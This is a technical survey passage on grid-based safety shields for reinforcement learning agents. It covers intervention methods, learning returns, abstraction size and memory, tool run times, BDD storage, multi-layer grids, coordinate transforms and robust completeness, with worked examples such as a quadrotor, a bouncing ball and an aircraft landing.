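No single type performed best in all published comparisons. Krasowski and colleagues tested all three types on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. Replacement with a random safe action performed best on average. In Stolz and colleagues' 2024 experiments, however, masking was clearly better than replacement on a navigation task, with average returns between −20 and 19 for the three masks and −60 for replacement. On two quadrotor tasks, masks and replacement performed about equally well.

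Part of the disagreement probably comes from the older box-shaped mask, which fits the quadrotor's allowed actions poorly because its rotors' effects are linked. The share of the action range that is allowed may matter too. It averaged 70% in the navigation task but only 25% to 28% in the quadrotor tasks, and Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking has an advantage when this share isn't too small. If so, the best method could depend on the cell size, but this is a guess because none of these experiments used a grid shield.

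The designer also has to decide which action to record for training when the shield changes the agent's choice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the executed action. In the quadrotor experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, especially for algorithms that assume all data comes from the current policy. Recording the agent's original choice and penalizing each intervention worked best for both methods.

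Whichever method the designer picks, every state needs at least one allowed action. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) note in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a solver can search for a safe alternative at run time but can't guarantee that one always exists. A sound grid shield guarantees a safe action throughout its winning region.

### Returns under grid shields

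Brorholt and his co-authors ran two sets of experiments to measure how well agents learn under grid shields. In the 2023 paper, they compared shielding during training with shielding only afterwards. In one task, a car has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. When a shield added after training blocks an action, several others may be allowed, so the researchers also tried different rules for choosing one.

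| When the shield acts, and how it picks a substitute | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| After training, random allowed action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| After training, fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| After training, lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| After training, the agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| During training | 6,912 | not applicable |

Shielding during training reduced the cost by 39% compared with a random substitute. Even the best substitution rule had a cost 56% higher than training with the shield, probably because an agent trained without the shield builds its strategy around actions that the shield later blocks. The number of interventions is a poor guide to performance, since the rule with the lowest cost among the four intervened most often.

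The experiment doesn't show how cell size affects learning, because all the agents in this task used cells of width 0.5. The paper's other learning experiments also used only one grid per task.

In the 2024 paper, Brorholt and colleagues compared agents with no shield, agents with a shield computed in the original coordinates, and agents with a shield computed in transformed coordinates, such as polar coordinates for the satellite. The table gives the returns for agents that learned in the original coordinates.

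| Task | No shield | Original coordinates | Transformed coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite (higher is better) | 1.123 | 0.786 | 1.499 |
| Bouncing ball (lower is better) | 39.897 | 37.607 | 36.593 |
| Cart and pole (lower is better) | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.001 |

The satellite earns rewards by visiting targets that appear at random positions. With the original shield, the agent earned 30% less than the unshielded agent, perhaps because that shield blocks a large safe area around the central obstacle. With the transformed shield, it earned 33% more than the unshielded agent. A good shield can therefore help an agent learn, probably because the agent has fewer useless actions to try.

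These results don't isolate cell size either. The shape, size and number of the cells changed together, and the better shields had fewer cells. The researchers chose the grid sizes by eye so that the plots of the shields looked similar, and they note that neither shield in a pair allows everything the other does. The table doesn't include the spread between training runs, so it's hard to judge the smaller differences.

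To isolate the effect of η, an experiment would have to vary only η, keep the coordinates, inputs, successor method and learning algorithm fixed, and repeat the training with several seeds. If each finer grid subdivides the coarser one and the images are exact, the finer shield allows everything the coarser one does, so the best possible return can't get worse. But the agent may take longer to find a good policy because it has more actions to explore.

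## Counting cells, transitions and memory

Smaller cells, more inputs and wider successor boxes all enlarge the transition table, and their effects multiply. A designer can estimate the table's size with a few multiplications before running anything.

### The formulas

Suppose the domain has width Dᵢ in dimension i, the cells have width ηᵢ, and the successor box has half-width r'ᵢ, including any allowance for sensor error. With ∏ for the product over all n dimensions, the sizes are:

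- cells: ∏ (Dᵢ/ηᵢ)
- cell–input pairs: cells × inputs
- successors per pair: about ∏ (2r'ᵢ/ηᵢ + 1)
- transitions: pairs × successors per pair

The vehicle in the maze has 51 × 51 × 35 = 91,035 cells and 49 inputs, or about 4.5 million cell-input pairs. The third formula gives 9.2 successors per pair, or 41 million transitions. Reissig and colleagues counted 37.3 million. The estimate is probably too high because it includes pairs that lead out of the grid, and the table has no transitions for those.

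Without disturbances or sensor error, the successor box shrinks in proportion to the cell, so the number of successors per pair stays the same. Halving η then multiplies the number of cells and transitions by 2ⁿ, which is 4 for two state variables and 64 for six. A disturbance adds a fixed length to the box regardless of cell size, so halving η also increases the number of successors per pair. In the worst case, this multiplies the number of transitions by almost 4ⁿ.

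The table is based on 100 cells per axis, 10 inputs, successor boxes twice as wide as the cells, and 8 bytes per transition to store the successor cell's index. The last column also uses a speed of 14 million transitions a second, which Reissig and colleagues reached with their aircraft model.

| State variables | Cells | Transitions | Memory | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 9 × 10⁵ | 7.2 MB | 0.06 s |
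| 3 | 10⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 2.2 GB | 19 s |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 8.1 × 10¹⁰ | 650 GB | 1.6 hours |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 2.4 × 10¹³ | 190 TB | 20 days |
| 6 | 10¹² | 7.3 × 10¹⁵ | 58 PB | 17 years |

Each extra variable multiplies the number of transitions by 300, because there are 100 times as many cells and each cell has 3 times as many successors. Memory is a tighter limit than build time. With four variables, the build takes less than two hours, but storing the table requires a very large server.

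These times also assume that the program finds the successor cells directly, which it can do on a uniform grid by dividing the coordinates of the box's edges by the cell width and rounding. The basic algorithm in the tutorial by Peper and colleagues instead tests every cell of the grid for overlap with every box. That takes a million tests for their running example, which has 1,000 cells, and a trillion for a grid of a million cells.

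### The aircraft-landing model

The aircraft model of Reissig and colleagues is a good test of the formulas because its table is large. Speed, flight-path angle and altitude each have 210 intervals, which gives 210³ = 9,261,000 cells and, with 20 inputs, 185 million cell-input pairs. The abstraction has about 9.38 billion transitions, or roughly 51 per pair. Building it took 674 seconds on a 3.1 GHz Xeon processor, and computing the landing controller took another 26 seconds.

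Fifty-one successors per pair is about 3.7 per axis, which is a lot for such small cells and is partly because of disturbances. A cell covers only 0.014 degrees of flight-path angle, but actuator errors within their bound can turn the path by up to 0.11 degrees, or eight cells, per second. Finer cells would therefore increase the number of successors per pair as well as the number of pairs.

At 8 bytes per transition, the full list would take 75 GB. The successors of each pair form a rectangular block of cells, so a program can store just two opposite corners of the block instead. This takes 16 bytes per pair, or 3 GB in total.

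The finished shield is smaller still, because it needs only one bit for each cell-input pair, to record whether it allows that input in that cell. For a grid of this size, that comes to 23 MB. Memory is therefore mostly a problem during construction, unless the shield has to run on a small embedded processor.

*Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers* (Meyer, Rungger and colleagues, 2017) goes up to four state variables with a pole on a cart. The abstraction, built with SCOTS, has 2.3 million cells, 101 inputs and 3.1 billion transitions, and computing the safety controller took just under an hour. This task is closer to shielding than the landing is, since the pole only has to stay in the upper half of its circle and the cart on its track.

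This model has only about 13 transitions per pair, although a box as wide as a cell would overlap 16 cells on average in four dimensions. Many pairs probably have none, because strong inputs often lead out of the grid. The strongest input changes the cart's velocity by 1.75 in one period, and the permitted range runs only from −1.4 to 1.4. The model is also coarse, and the researchers suspect that many of its transitions can't occur in the real system. They note that a finer grid is often impossible because of its size.

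### Run times of SCOTS, PESSOA and CoSyMA

Rungger and Zamani compared SCOTS with other tools on two models. In the first, a vehicle has to reach a target in a maze without hitting an obstacle. Their comparison includes a tool from the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich, where Reissig and Weber worked.

| Tool | Processor | Transitions | Build | Solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PESSOA | Core 2 Duo, 2.4 GHz | 34.0 million | 13,509 s | 535 s |
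| SCOTS | i7, 3.5 GHz | 37.3 million | 100 s | 413 s |
| Munich tool | i7, 2.9 GHz | 28.4 million | 2.33 s | 0.22 s |

The three tools ran on different machines, but the clock speeds differ by less than a factor of 1.5, while the build times differ by a factor of almost 6,000. Most of the difference in build time must therefore come from the software. Rungger and Zamani explain that PESSOA does part of the work for nonlinear systems in Matlab, which is slow. They attribute the gap between SCOTS and the Munich tool mainly to SCOTS storing transitions in binary decision diagrams.

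Solving times also differ because SCOTS recomputes the set of winning cells in every round, while the Munich tool uses an algorithm similar to Dijkstra's shortest-path method, which handles each cell only when its status changes. The same idea works for safety games, so if solving the game takes longer than computing the abstraction, a designer should look at the solver before making the grid coarser.

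The second model is the DC-DC converter that Girard and colleagues used, with a pure safety task.

| Tool and abstraction | Build | Solve |
|---|---|---|
| PESSOA, one successor per pair | 478.7 s | 65.2 s |
| PESSOA, several successors per pair | 934.4 s | 91.1 s |
| SCOTS | 18.1 s | 75.4 s |
| CoSyMA | not reported | 8.32 s |

PESSOA and SCOTS ran on the same 3.5 GHz machine in this comparison, and both did all the work in compiled code. SCOTS still built its abstraction 26 to 52 times as fast as PESSOA, which surprised Rungger and Zamani. They took CoSyMA's time from its own paper and listed no processor for it. They attribute CoSyMA's lead to using hash tables instead of decision diagrams. But CoSyMA also relies on the converter's stability and uses nested grids, so it may have solved a smaller game.

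### What binary decision diagrams save

A binary decision diagram (BDD) stores a set as a series of yes-or-no tests. For a set of cells, the program writes each cell's number in binary and tests one bit at a time until it can tell whether the cell belongs to the set. To keep the diagram small, the program drops any test whose two answers lead to the same place and keeps only one copy of any identical parts.

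For example, take a row of 1,024 cells in which the first 512 are winning. A plain table needs 1,024 bits, while a BDD only has to test the leading bit. Large blocks of similar cells take up little space in a BDD, which is why *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* counts BDDs among the practical advantages of grid methods.

A BDD can also store transitions, by testing the bits of both the starting cell and the successor. Its size then depends heavily on the order of the tests. For example, an input might keep the system in whichever of the 1,024 cells it started in. A diagram that tests the first bit of both cells, then the second bit of both, and so on, needs 30 tests to represent this. One that tests all ten bits of the starting cell before those of the successor needs 3,069, which is more than the 1,024 transitions it represents. Finding the best order is NP-complete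 (Zapreev, Verdier and Mazo, 2018, *Optimal symbolic controllers determinization for BDD storage*), so software relies on heuristics.

A BDD is slower to build than an array. Adding a transition to an array takes one write, but it may force a BDD to be restructured. In the vehicle example, SCOTS, which uses a BDD, built about 370,000 transitions a second, while the Munich tool, which uses an array, built about 12 million. The example didn't need a BDD, because its 37 million transitions take only 300 MB at 8 bytes each.

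The size of a finished controller's BDD depends more on how regular the controller is than on how many entries it has. When Zapreev and colleagues stored controllers for a DC motor, the file was 24 kB with 20,001 inputs and 13 kB with 50,001. An aircraft controller with 20 inputs took 2.9 MB. This is about an eighth of the 23 MB that a plain table would need on the grid used by Reissig and colleagues, although the two grids may differ. Practical controllers can still reach hundreds of megabytes.

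Most of the paper is about shrinking these files further by keeping only one input per cell, which reduced the aircraft controller to 0.15 MB. Keeping one input suits a controller that acts alone, but not a shield for a learning agent.

### Computing transitions only when needed

A program doesn't have to store the transitions. Solving a safety game only requires checking whether each pair has a losing successor, so the program can keep one bit per pair and recompute the successor box at each check. For the aircraft, this would reduce memory use from gigabytes to 23 MB, but recomputing the boxes over twenty rounds could take almost four hours, compared with 11 minutes for building the transitions once.

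Backward boxes like those of ABS avoid the repetition. When a cell drops out of the winning region, the program computes its backward box for each input and blocks that input in every cell the box touches. Each cell drops out at most once, so the program never needs more than one backward box per cell and input. (Moves out of the domain need a separate check.)

*Graph Contextual Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Directed Controller Synthesis* (2025) mentions a lazy technique that computes the abstraction on demand during synthesis. How much computation this saves depends on how many cell-input pairs synthesis can skip. Building a most permissive shield requires deciding whether to allow each input in every winning cell, so fewer pairs can be skipped than in a task with one starting state and one target.

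### More processors

The successors of one pair don't depend on those of any other, so the work is easy to divide among processors. Tools such as pFaces and IMPaCT do this. *IMPaCT* (2024) is for systems with random disturbances and calculates the lowest and highest probability of moving from each cell to each other cell. Its running time is proportional to

2κ · (cells × inputs × disturbance values) × cells / threads,

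where κ is the cost of one optimisation. The number of cells appears twice because the tool considers every pair of cells, so halving η multiplies the work by 4ⁿ even if few of the transitions are possible. The number of threads appears only once, as a divisor.

Extra processors therefore improve resolution only slightly. In the table of 100 cells per axis, a thousand times as many processors would compensate for about 1.2 extra state variables. With six variables, doubling the number of processors allows cells to be only 11% narrower in the same computing time, or about 6% narrower for IMPaCT. Adding processors does not change the memory needed for a stored table.

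### Compressing the finished shield

Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so a shield can store whole regions instead of single cells. Brorholt and colleagues do this with an algorithm called CAAP, which starts with every cell as its own region. It picks a region, chooses a dimension at random and tries to extend the region by one step in that direction. The extension is legal under three conditions:

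1. All cells in the larger region allow the same set of actions.
2. The region doesn't overlap one that the algorithm has already finished.
3. It doesn't cut another region in a way that leaves more than one box.

If only the third condition fails, the algorithm tries extending the region past the part it would have cut. When the region can't grow in any dimension, the algorithm leaves it as it is and moves on to the next. The result is a decision tree in which each inner node compares one variable with a threshold and each leaf holds a set of allowed actions.

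| Model | Cells | Regions | Time to compute the shield | Time to compress it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 218 s | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 | 1,430 s | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 82 s | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

Compression shrinks the ball's shield by a factor of 481. This slightly overstates the reduction, because half of the shield's cells describe a ball that has already stopped, and all of those are unsafe. Without them the factor is about 240, similar to the converter's. The compressed shield allows exactly the same actions as the original, unlike the one-input controllers of Zapreev and colleagues.

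Compression also reduces the memory needed to store a finer grid. Most of the regions probably lie along curved boundaries, where boxes have to follow a staircase of cells. In two dimensions, halving the cell width should roughly double the number of steps, while the number of cells quadruples. But CAAP starts from a finished shield, so it doesn't reduce the time or memory needed to compute that shield.

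The computing times in the table also depend on more than the number of cells. The converter has a tenth as many cells as the ball but took more than six times as long. The converter's behaviour is partly random, so the tool repeated every simulation 20 times, while it ran each of the ball's simulations once.

### How many state variables a uniform grid can handle

The largest number of state variables on a uniform grid in recent tool papers appears to be 14, in a test of IMPaCT. The size of such a grid also depends on the number of cells per axis. With three cells per axis, 14 variables give 4.8 million cells, and a full matrix of probabilities between them would take 183 TB for a single input. With two, there are 16,384 cells and the matrix takes 2.1 GB, so the test probably used about two cells on most axes. The traffic model with eight queues was similarly coarse.

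A grid this coarse can work if each variable only has to stay on the right side of a threshold, but it can't represent a braking distance, which needs enough speed and position cells to show the car slowing down. The aircraft's 9.3 million cells would give 55 per axis with four variables, 14 with six and 3 with fourteen. Three or four variables is therefore a realistic limit for a uniform grid on one machine when the controller has to react in time. Going further usually means giving up the uniform grid, for instance by combining grids of different coarseness. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) reports that this gives smaller abstractions.

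## Getting a larger winning region from fewer cells

A designer who has run out of memory can still change the cell widths, reuse results from one cell in another, or use fine cells only where they matter. The largest gains in published examples come from better coordinates, but finding such coordinates takes some insight into how the system moves, so it makes sense to try the more mechanical methods first.

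### Different widths along each axis

The number of successors per cell–input pair is about ∏ (2r'ᵢ/ηᵢ + 1), but r' itself depends on all the cell widths, because an error in one coordinate can spread to the others. Weber, Rungger and Reissig (2017), in *Optimized State Space Grids for Abstractions*, write this dependence out. For a growth bound β(r) = e^{Lτ}r + v and a sensor error z, the expected number of successors is

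E(η) = ∏ᵢ (pᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼηⱼ)/ηᵢ, with A = I + e^{Lτ} and p = 2(Az + v),

where I is the identity matrix. They fix the volume of a cell, and with it the number of cells, and look for the widths that minimise E. If the growth bound varies with the input, they minimise the sum over all inputs. The problem isn't convex in the widths, but it is convex in their logarithms, so a standard solver can find the best shape.

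They tested this on a double pendulum on a cart, with two angles, two angular velocities and five inputs. The task was to swing the outer pole upright while the inner one hangs down.

| | Equal division | Optimised widths |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (inner angle, outer angle, two velocities) | 118, 118, 118, 118 | 114, 378, 67, 67 |
| Cells | 194 million | 193 million |
| Transitions | 55.7 billion | 30.3 billion |
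| Memory | 206 GB | 134 GB |
| Time to build | 2.5 hours | 73 minutes |
| Controller | none on this grid | found |

The formula predicted both transition counts to within 2%, so a designer can use it to compare cell shapes before building the abstraction. The optimiser made the cells much narrower in the outer angle, probably because an error in that angle quickly causes errors in both velocities.

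However, a grid with fewer transitions doesn't always have a larger winning region. In the braking car example, with a period of 0.2 s, position cells 0.2 m wide and speed cells 0.5 m/s wide, each pair has 5 successors on average without disturbances. Doubling the position width and halving the speed width keeps the number of cells the same and reduces the average to 4.25. But stopping from 4 m/s now takes 2.4 m (six position cells) instead of 2 m (ten cells).

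For this car, E has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the speed cells get narrower and the position cells get wider. Weber and colleagues prove exactly when a unique best shape exists. A sensor error in every coordinate is enough to guarantee one, since very narrow cells then have many successors. In any case, the designer should first set an upper limit on each width, based on what the task needs. In the pendulum test, the limit was 0.17 for every coordinate, and both velocity widths ended up at that limit.

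### Sparse dynamics

In many systems, the next value of one variable depends on only a few of the others. For the vehicle in the maze, the next x₁ depends on x₁, the heading and the two inputs, but not on x₂. The usual algorithm still repeats the same calculation for all 51 values of x₂.

Gruber and colleagues compute each coordinate's successors separately, using only the variables it depends on, and then combine the results. With g intervals per variable, n state variables and m inputs, the usual loop takes about g^(n+m) steps. Theirs takes about n·g^h, where h is the largest number of variables that any one coordinate depends on. For the vehicle, this is about 177,000 small calculations instead of 4.5 million large ones. The build time fell from 104.0 seconds to 2.3 with identical transitions.

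The method works with upright boxes but not with tilted zonotopes. In continuous time, the designer also has to account for indirect effects. For example, a car's acceleration doesn't appear in the equation for its position, but it changes the speed, which changes the position within the same period.

Because the abstraction stays the same, so does the winning region. The saved time helps only if the designer uses it for smaller cells, and solving the game may then become the obstacle. Gruber and colleagues built an abstraction of a traffic network with 51 roads and 3.3 × 10⁶² transitions, which a binary decision diagram stored in hundreds of kilobytes. They then computed shields that keep every queue below 80% of capacity, with ten intervals per road. This took 2.5 minutes for 12 roads and 4.3 hours for 15. Both grids have far more variables than the three or four that a plain table can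 handle, but a chain of similar junctions is unusually regular.

### Symmetry

A vehicle on a flat floor moves the same way wherever it starts. On a uniform grid, shifting a cell by a whole number of cell widths therefore shifts its successors by the same amount. A program needs to compute only one list of successors for each heading and input, or 1,715 lists instead of 4.5 million for the vehicle in the maze. The obstacles don't break this symmetry, because they affect only the cells' labels.

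Rotation is harder to use, because turning a square grid by a few degrees doesn't give the same grid. In *Symmetry-based Abstraction Algorithm for Accelerating Symbolic Control Synthesis*, Sibai, Huriot and colleagues (2024) handle both translation and rotation symmetry for a model ship that has to dock. They compute one reachable set from the origin for each of 729 inputs. For each cell, they shift and rotate the stored set to match the cell's corners and put a box around the results.

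This can add spurious transitions. A current from the north hits the ship from a different side at each heading, so the stored set has to allow for currents from every side. Each component of the current can be up to 41% stronger in the calculation than in reality. The box can also be slightly too small, because a rotated point may reach furthest at a heading between two corners. If the shield needs a proof, the box should include a margin for this.

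Sibai and colleagues also use symmetry to decide which inputs to try first. They group cells with similar positions relative to the target and obstacles, and start with the inputs that worked for other cells in the group. Their fastest version was 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as the ordinary search, taking 6.4 hours instead of 10.9 on the finest grid. But it tried only about 400 of the 729 inputs for each cell in each round. When they kept the new order but let the search try all 729, the total time on the smallest grid rose from 2,496 seconds to 3,791, because choosing the order took longer than it saved. This ordering is of little use for a shield, which has to check every input in every winning cell.

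### Coarse and fine layers

Large cells are often good enough in the middle of the winning region, where a small error does no harm. Hsu and colleagues use several grids, each with cells twice as wide and a period twice as long as the one below, and compute fine transitions only where coarse cells fail. Their tool, MASCOT, builds on SCOTS. For a safety task, the algorithm starts with all the safe states as candidates and repeats these steps:

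1. On the coarsest grid, keep each candidate cell that has an input whose successors are all candidates. The first time, this requires the transitions of every safe coarse cell.
2. Don't discard the cells that fail. Go to the next finer grid, compute transitions only for the part that failed, and run the same test there.
3. Continue down to the finest grid, and discard for good whatever fails on it.
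4. Combine the parts that passed on any grid. These are the new candidates. If they differ from the old ones, start again on the coarsest grid.

The algorithm runs only one round of the game on each grid before moving to the next, because finishing the game on the coarse grid first would keep only the coarse cells from which the system can stay safe without relying on finer cells.

Consider the system x⁺ = 1.5x + u with cells 0.3 and 0.1 wide, exact images and, for simplicity, the same period on both grids. The coarse grid alone gives the winning region [−0.75, 0.75], and the fine grid alone gives [−0.95, 0.95]. With both layers, the outermost candidate fine cell moves in from 1.9 to 1.5, 1.3, 1.1, 1 and 0.9, exactly as it did on the fine grid. The final region is again [−0.95, 0.95], but it has nine cells instead of 19, with five coarse cells in the middle and two fine cells at each end.

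The saving in computation is much smaller. The algorithm needs transitions for 37 cells, all 13 coarse ones and 24 fine ones, while the fine grid alone needs 39. Most of the safe set here lies outside the winning region, and the algorithm has to examine all of that part at the finest resolution before discarding it. The saving grows with more state variables, because the coarse layer then has a much smaller share of the cells.

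Hsu and colleagues prove that the combined region is at least as large as the finest grid would give alone. They report times for a small robot that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles, using three layers. (For tasks with a target the steps differ, because the winning region grows outwards from the target.)

| Method | Build | Solve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest grid only | 2,590 s | 818 s | 3,408 s |
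| Three layers, all transitions in advance | 2,628 s | 73 s | 2,701 s |
| Three layers, transitions only where needed | 588 s | 21 s | 609 s |

Most of the gain comes from transitions the algorithm never computes, so it depends on the amount of open space. With more obstacles, the lazy version had to explore more of the finest grid. With 20 obstacles, it explored that entire grid, and the extra bookkeeping made it slightly slower than computing everything in advance.

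The safety example is the DC-DC converter with a finest grid of 640,000 cells. With six layers, the coarsest grid has 625 cells, and the two coarsest layers cover most of the safe set. Once it had several layers, the lazy method was again clearly faster than a single grid. For safety tasks, however, computing every layer in advance is always slower than using the finest grid alone, because the finest game doesn't use the coarse results.

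Layering also gives a learning agent fewer choices. In the one-dimensional example, the fine grid allows 35 combinations of a fine cell and an input, while the layered shield allows 31, because each coarse cell can permit only the inputs that are safe throughout it. If the layers use different periods, the agent also has to hold its input for longer in the coarse cells. The designer can restore the lost choices by testing every winning fine cell against the final region, but this extra work offsets part of the saving from using fewer cells.

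### Better coordinates

A square grid failed completely for the oscillator because the adversary could use the rounding to move the state inwards, although every real orbit keeps its radius. Brorholt and colleagues solve this by placing the grid on new coordinates, in this case angle and radius. Because the radius is an invariant (the motion doesn't change it), the image of a cell covers exactly the cell's own range of radii, and the adversary can never move the state out of that range.

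This works only if the cells are half-open. With closed cells, the image touches the neighbouring cells on both sides, so the abstraction lists them as successors and the adversary can drift inwards again. Numerical rounding can have the same effect.

To find the successors of a cell in the new coordinates, the program

1. maps the cell back to the original coordinates,
2. applies the original dynamics for one period, and
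3. maps the result forward and lists the cells it meets.

While the system runs, the shield converts each measured state and looks up its cell. Sensor errors need care near the origin, where a small error in position becomes a large error in angle.

Brorholt and colleagues prove that the shield is sound for any transformation, in the sense that the state stays inside the computed region. That region contains only safe states if the transformation is one-to-one. If the transformation merges several states, the designer should label a cell safe only when every original state that maps into it is safe.

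The researchers tried the method on three systems. The last column gives the size of the shield after they converted it to a decision tree and compressed it.

| System and coordinates | Cells | Time | Tree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, x and y | 176,400 | 161 s | 4,913 |
| Satellite, angle and radius | 27,300 | 10 s | 544 |
| Ball, velocity and height | 520,000 | 19 min | 940 |
| Ball, energy and velocity | 650 | 1.3 s | 49 |
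| Cart and pole, angle and angular velocity | 900 | 0.51 s | 99 |
| Cart and pole, angle and shifted velocity | 400 | 0.24 s | 32 |

All six shields come from simulated transitions, so the sizes and times don't carry over directly to a method with guaranteed bounds.

In the satellite example, polar coordinates suit the central obstacle, but each smaller obstacle has a tail of unsafe states behind it, from which the satellite can't move in or out quickly enough to avoid the obstacle. These tails still require fairly small cells, so the number of cells falls by only a factor of 6.5.

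**The bouncing ball.** For a ball of mass 1 at height p and velocity v, the energy is

E = 9.81p + v²/2.

The ball's energy E stays constant in free flight and changes only when the ball bounces or the player hits it. The player can hit the ball only above 4 m, and energy alone doesn't determine whether the ball is above that height. Adding the velocity v solves this, because E and v together determine the height p.

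With energy and height as the coordinates, every cell came out unsafe, because they determine v² but not the sign of v. A ball at 5 m with an energy of 60 may be rising or falling at 4.7 m/s, and the adversary can pick either at every step. It can therefore treat a ball that has just bounced as still falling, make it bounce again at once, and repeat this until the ball stops. Each bounce can remove up to 28% of the energy, and the ball never gets high enough to be hit. So a good coordinate can fail when paired with one that omits information needed for safety.

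**The cart and pole.** The researchers knew of no useful invariant here, so they worked from the rough boundaries that the failed 20 × 20 grid gave after three rounds. At each angle θ, they took the midpoint between the upper and lower boundaries, then fitted a cubic polynomial to these midpoints:

q(θ) = −141.6953θ³ − 4.5508θ.

The fitted curve q(θ) falls from about 2.3 rad/s at one end of the permitted range of angles to −2.3 rad/s at the other. Cells on the original grid can only follow this slope in steps. Replacing the angular velocity ω with ω − q(θ) flattens the boundaries, and a 20 × 20 grid then gives a usable shield. An inaccurate fit may shrink the winning region but doesn't make the shield unsound, because the change of variables is one-to-one for any polynomial q. The method is therefore fairly safe to try, although one successful example doesn't show how often it works.

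### Cells that are not boxes

Calbert's thesis goes further and gives up the predefined grid. It builds cells of different sizes and shapes one at a time, where the task requires them, and gives each cell its own local feedback controller. Ellipsoids are a natural shape for these cells because a linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid, and a local controller can then aim to steer the whole cell into a single successor.

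Ellipsoids can't fill a space without gaps or overlaps, so a state may belong to several cells. With an alternating simulation relation, the controller may then need a copy of the abstraction at runtime to track the right cell. *Memoryless concretization relation* shows how to avoid this by adding transitions to the abstraction, which makes it more nondeterministic.

A safety shield doesn't need the extra transitions because it can use any winning cell that contains the current state, and each winning cell guarantees that the next state will also lie in a winning cell. Together, the listed successors only have to cover the image, so the designer can choose the most favourable cover.

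A bigger drawback for shielding is that Calbert's method builds cells for one control problem and ignores regions irrelevant to it. A learning agent may try to explore those regions.

### Splitting the system

If a system has several loosely connected parts, the designer can use compositional synthesis, which computes a shield for each part and treats the influence of the others as a disturbance. Two parts with three variables each and 100 cells per axis need two grids of a million cells each, while a joint grid needs a trillion. Gruber and colleagues point out that their method for sparse dynamics can still speed up the computation for each part.

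The disturbance has to cover everything the other parts might do, which makes the separate shields more cautious. For example, take two copies of the earlier system with a weak link between them:

x⁺ = 1.5x + u + 0.1y, y⁺ = 1.5y + v + 0.1x,

where u and v can each be −0.5, 0 or 0.5. Suppose each shield assumes only that the other variable stays between −e and e. At the edge of its range, x then needs 1.5e − 0.5 + 0.1e ≤ e, so e can be at most 0.83. The state x = 0.9, y = −0.5 lies outside this square, yet a controller that sees both variables can keep it safe. The inputs u = −0.5 and v = 0.5 lead to x = 0.8 and y = −0.16, which is back inside. The separate shields miss this because they have to assume that y may be pushing x outwards, when in fact it is pulling x back.

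## Whether refinement converges to the true winning region

When the winning region comes out empty, the designer has to decide whether to try a finer grid. Soundness doesn't help with that decision, because it applies only to shields that the computation finds. Some methods also have robust completeness, which guarantees that the computation will find a controller on a fine enough grid whenever one exists for a slightly perturbed system. With these methods, an empty region rules out a controller that could withstand disturbances of a certain size.

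### An abstraction between two perturbed systems

Take a system x⁺ = f(x, u), and let S(δ) be the version in which a disturbance can shift each coordinate of the next state by up to δ. Liu (2017), in *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis*, proved that for any 0 ≤ δ₁ < δ₂ there is a finite abstraction T that lies between S(δ₁) and S(δ₂), in this sense:

- any controller for T also works on S(δ₁);
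- if S(δ₂) has a controller, so does T.

The theorem covers every linear-time property, including safety and patrolling between two regions. It assumes that the states and inputs come from closed and bounded sets and that f is Lipschitz in both, with constant L. The bouncing ball has no Lipschitz constant, so the theorem does not apply to it. The designer also has to refine the input grid along with the cells. If the list of inputs stays fixed, the computed region can at best converge to the winning region for those inputs.

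The proof builds T from cells of width η and inputs spaced μ apart, with successor sets that exceed the true ones by at most ε. The first claim is the usual soundness argument with the disturbance δ₁ included. For the second, take a state x and an input u, and compare f(x, u) with an arbitrary state y in one of the successor cells that T lists. The two can differ for four reasons:

1. T considers every state in x's cell, up to η away from x, and rounds u to an input up to μ away. This moves the image by at most L(η + μ).
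2. The disturbance adds up to δ₁.
3. The inexact successor set adds up to ε.
4. T lists whole cells, so y can be up to η outside the computed set.

If δ₁ + L(η + μ) + ε + η ≤ δ₂, then y is also a possible next state of S(δ₂). The disturbance in S(δ₂) can therefore match every move of the adversary on the grid. A controller for T can pick one winning state in the current cell, take the input that the controller for S(δ₂) would use there, and round it. Every state in the next cell is then winning too.

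The controller for S(δ₂) must also keep some distance d from the unsafe states, and the cells must be narrower than d/2.

A positive δ₁ is useful in practice because it can cover sensor error. Liu shows that errors of up to e are harmless if (L + 1)e ≤ δ₁ and the designer enlarges the unsafe set by e. With L = 1.5, for example, an error of 0.02 requires δ₁ = 0.05. The factor L + 1 accounts for errors in both the current reading and the next one. (The scheme that failed in the four-state example accounted only for the next one.)

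### The rate for the hand-solved example

For x⁺ = 1.5x + u with three fixed inputs and exact images, μ and ε drop out, and one abstract step errs by at most 1.5η + η = 2.5η. To see what this guarantees, we need the winning region of the perturbed system. At its right-hand edge e, the strongest inward input must still work against the worst disturbance:

1.5e − 0.5 + δ ≤ e, so e ≤ 1 − 2δ.

The region is therefore [−1 + 2δ, 1 − 2δ] as long as δ is at most 0.25. For larger δ, the region is empty because the three inputs are too far apart. Setting δ = 2.5η guarantees that the region contains every state with |x| ≤ 1 − 5η.

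A safety task allows a better bound because the winning region consists of whole cells. If an image fits inside the region, all its successor cells do too. This removes the fourth source of error, so one step errs by 1.5η and the guarantee becomes |x| ≤ 1 − 3η. The table compares both bounds with the region the game gives, whose edge is at 1 − η/2 for these cell sizes.

| Cell size η | Guaranteed by the general theorem | Guaranteed for safety | Actual edge |
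|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | nothing | nothing | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.975 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.995 |

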